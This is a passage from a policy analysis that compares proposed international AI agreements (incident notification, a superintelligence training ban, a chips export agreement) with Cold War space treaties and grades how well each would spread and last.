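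**The leaders are only months apart.** In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. With a lead that short, the reassurance Vance gave the Senate in 1967 is weaker for AI. A few hidden bombs could not have changed the nuclear balance, but a hidden training run that gained six months of progress could change who leads in AI.

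The lead in frontier AI may have changed since 2025, but it would have to be nearly three times as long as it was then to match the 17 months between Johnson's proposal of the Outer Space Treaty and its entry into force. A government that leads in AI while negotiating a treaty could therefore fall behind before ratifying it.

A deal may also be easier to reach when rivals are nearly equal. Hatz cites an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China would refuse any deal to slow AI that left it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

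Under a strict cap on training, China might soon catch up with the United States. America's advantage in computing capacity would no longer help it train larger models, and the two countries' existing models would be only months apart. The United States would probably give up more than China, so it may be harder to persuade.

**AI changes faster than governments ratify treaties.** A general duty to report incidents could stay useful for decades, as the Outer Space Treaty's general terms have, but a limit on training compute could not. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists proposed thresholds for international rules that run from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. It also cites advice to revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months.

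Treaty drafters can plan for steady progress more easily than for a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. If a treaty's limit tightened on a fixed schedule, it would be far too loose right after a similar discovery. For this kind of problem, Khan proposes a permanent body that can adjust the rules, which the Outer Space Treaty does not have.

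### Differences that help an AI agreement

The most useful difference from rockets is that frontier AI takes thousands of specialised, advanced chips, which few companies can make. No supplier could have stopped either superpower from building rockets, and Europe built its own after the dispute over Symphonie. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". The founding powers of an AI agreement could therefore use chips both to reward members and to check what they do.

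Chips have limits as a tool of control. Hatz notes that they are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. Their value as a reward will also fall as Chinese manufacturers improve.

AI also matters now to countries that will never build a frontier model. Few governments had any practical use for space in 1967, but companies and public services in most countries now use AI, and a failure could reach them through those systems. These countries therefore have a better reason to join a warning scheme than most states had to join the Registration Convention. Few of them belong to anything similar yet. Chesterman cites a UN advisory body's finding that the G7 countries were party to all the prominent AI governance efforts it examined, while more than a hundred states were party to none.

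### Grading the three proposals

The grades below show how closely each proposal follows what worked in the space treaties, after allowing for these differences. They concern whether an agreement would spread and last, not how much danger it would remove.

| Decision | Notification and testing agreement | Treaty against premature superintelligence | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding group | **Good.** The United States and China can start alone and have agreed on a channel | **Fair.** It starts with the right two powers, but either could block decisions | **Fair.** The founders control the supply of chips, but China has no say in the terms |
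| Cost and checkability of the ban | **Good.** It costs little, and one hidden incident is unlikely to shift the balance | **Poor.** It costs a great deal, and one hidden success could defeat its purpose | **Fair.** Governments can count exported chips but cannot easily see how buyers use them |
| Offer to outsiders | **Fair.** Members get warnings and help with testing | **Fair.** Members get chips for permitted uses, but no route to a frontier model of their own | **Good.** Members get advanced chips that are hard to find elsewhere |
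| Future gains | **Good.** Members give up nothing that would justify a share of profits | **Poor.** The owners of today's best models keep earning while others cannot catch up | **Fair.** Buyers can earn their own profits while the supply lasts |
| Clauses | **Good.** The usual space clauses would nearly do | **Fair.** Members could change the limits, but the conditions for ending them are still open | **Fair.** Members would have to update the list of controlled chips and recover chips from states that leave |
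| States whose refusal would empty it | The United States or China | The United States or China; later, any other state able to train frontier models | The United States, Taiwan or the Netherlands |

The notification and testing agreement gets only a fair grade for what it offers members because AI testing is still immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. A government with no experts of its own might misread a good result as a guarantee. Warnings would be more dependable than test results, but the founders should publish the most urgent ones, which leaves less to reserve for members.

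Only a refusal by Washington or Beijing could make this agreement useless. If France or India stayed out, the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, could still warn each other of incidents. But the agreement would miss some incidents in other countries, especially those involving copied models.

The superintelligence treaty would also fail at once if either of the two leading countries refused to join. If both joined, others could still undermine it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that without worldwide enforcement, the next closest country would catch up with the leaders in a couple of years. They would mainly guard against this by denying chips to non-members, so Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have to cooperate too.

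Those governments would have little say at first, because only the two founders would sit on the council until it admitted others. The International Atomic Energy Agency shares power more widely. According to Wasil and colleagues, its board has 35 members. Thirteen hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the member states elect the other 22. A similar board would raise the treaty's grade for its founding group but make quick decisions harder.

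A Secure Chips Agreement could begin without China, but it would need the main suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. If Taiwan's chipmakers or the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines sold freely to non-members, other states would have much less reason to accept the agreement's conditions. South Korea and Japan matter for similar reasons, though their refusal might only weaken the agreement.

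The Pax Silica bloc is growing but has agreed to little so far. In November 2026 the United States, India and eight other members signed a declaration in San Francisco, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). China's state-run Science and Technology Daily still attacked it in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). China would probably object much more strongly to a binding agreement on chips.

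Admitting China later could also make a chips agreement harder to update. Wasil and colleagues describe the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology by consensus. Russia is a member and has been accused of blocking updates to the control lists. If the founders of a chips agreement also required consensus, any member, including China, could keep new chips off the control list, which would soon be out of date.

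### Where reasonable judges would differ

The largest disagreement would be over what the grades leave out. The notification agreement gets good grades partly because it requires little, and Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty was easy to keep for the same reason. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, so they would think a popular agreement that left training unrestricted missed the main danger.

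A small change in a treaty's chance of being concluded can change which agreement is expected to reduce danger more. To use invented numbers, suppose governments had a 60 percent chance of concluding a notification agreement that removed 2 percent of the danger, and a 3 percent chance of concluding a superintelligence treaty that removed half of it. The expected reduction would be 1.2 percent for the notification agreement and 1.5 percent for the treaty. If the treaty's chance were only 2 percent, its expected reduction would fall to 1 percent, below that of the notification agreement. Nobody can estimate such chances closely enough to determine which would reduce danger more.

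Scholefield and colleagues propose a middle course, a treaty that would require audits above a compute threshold and let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The founding powers would give up less than under a general halt because training could continue as long as the auditors were satisfied. But the auditors would rely on the same immature tests, and each government would have to accept a pause that foreign institutes supported.

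Judges could also differ on how willing the founders are to slow down. Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers not to rule out a slowdown by the two leaders either. Someone who expects a serious accident to change the leaders' minds might grade the superintelligence treaty higher on its founding group.

A sceptic could reasonably lower the notification agreement's grade for checkability to fair, because governments may stay silent about the incidents that matter most, as Moscow did before Cosmos 954 fell on Canada. The agreement would be worth signing even if it produced only some of the warnings it should, but governments should not relax their own monitoring because of it.

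The grades for the chips agreement depend most on how quickly China can make its own advanced chips. If China needs ten years, the founders have time to attract buyers and settle the rules before a rival supplier appears. If it needs three, buyers could soon choose the seller with the fewest conditions, and the grade for the offer to outsiders would fall from good to poor.
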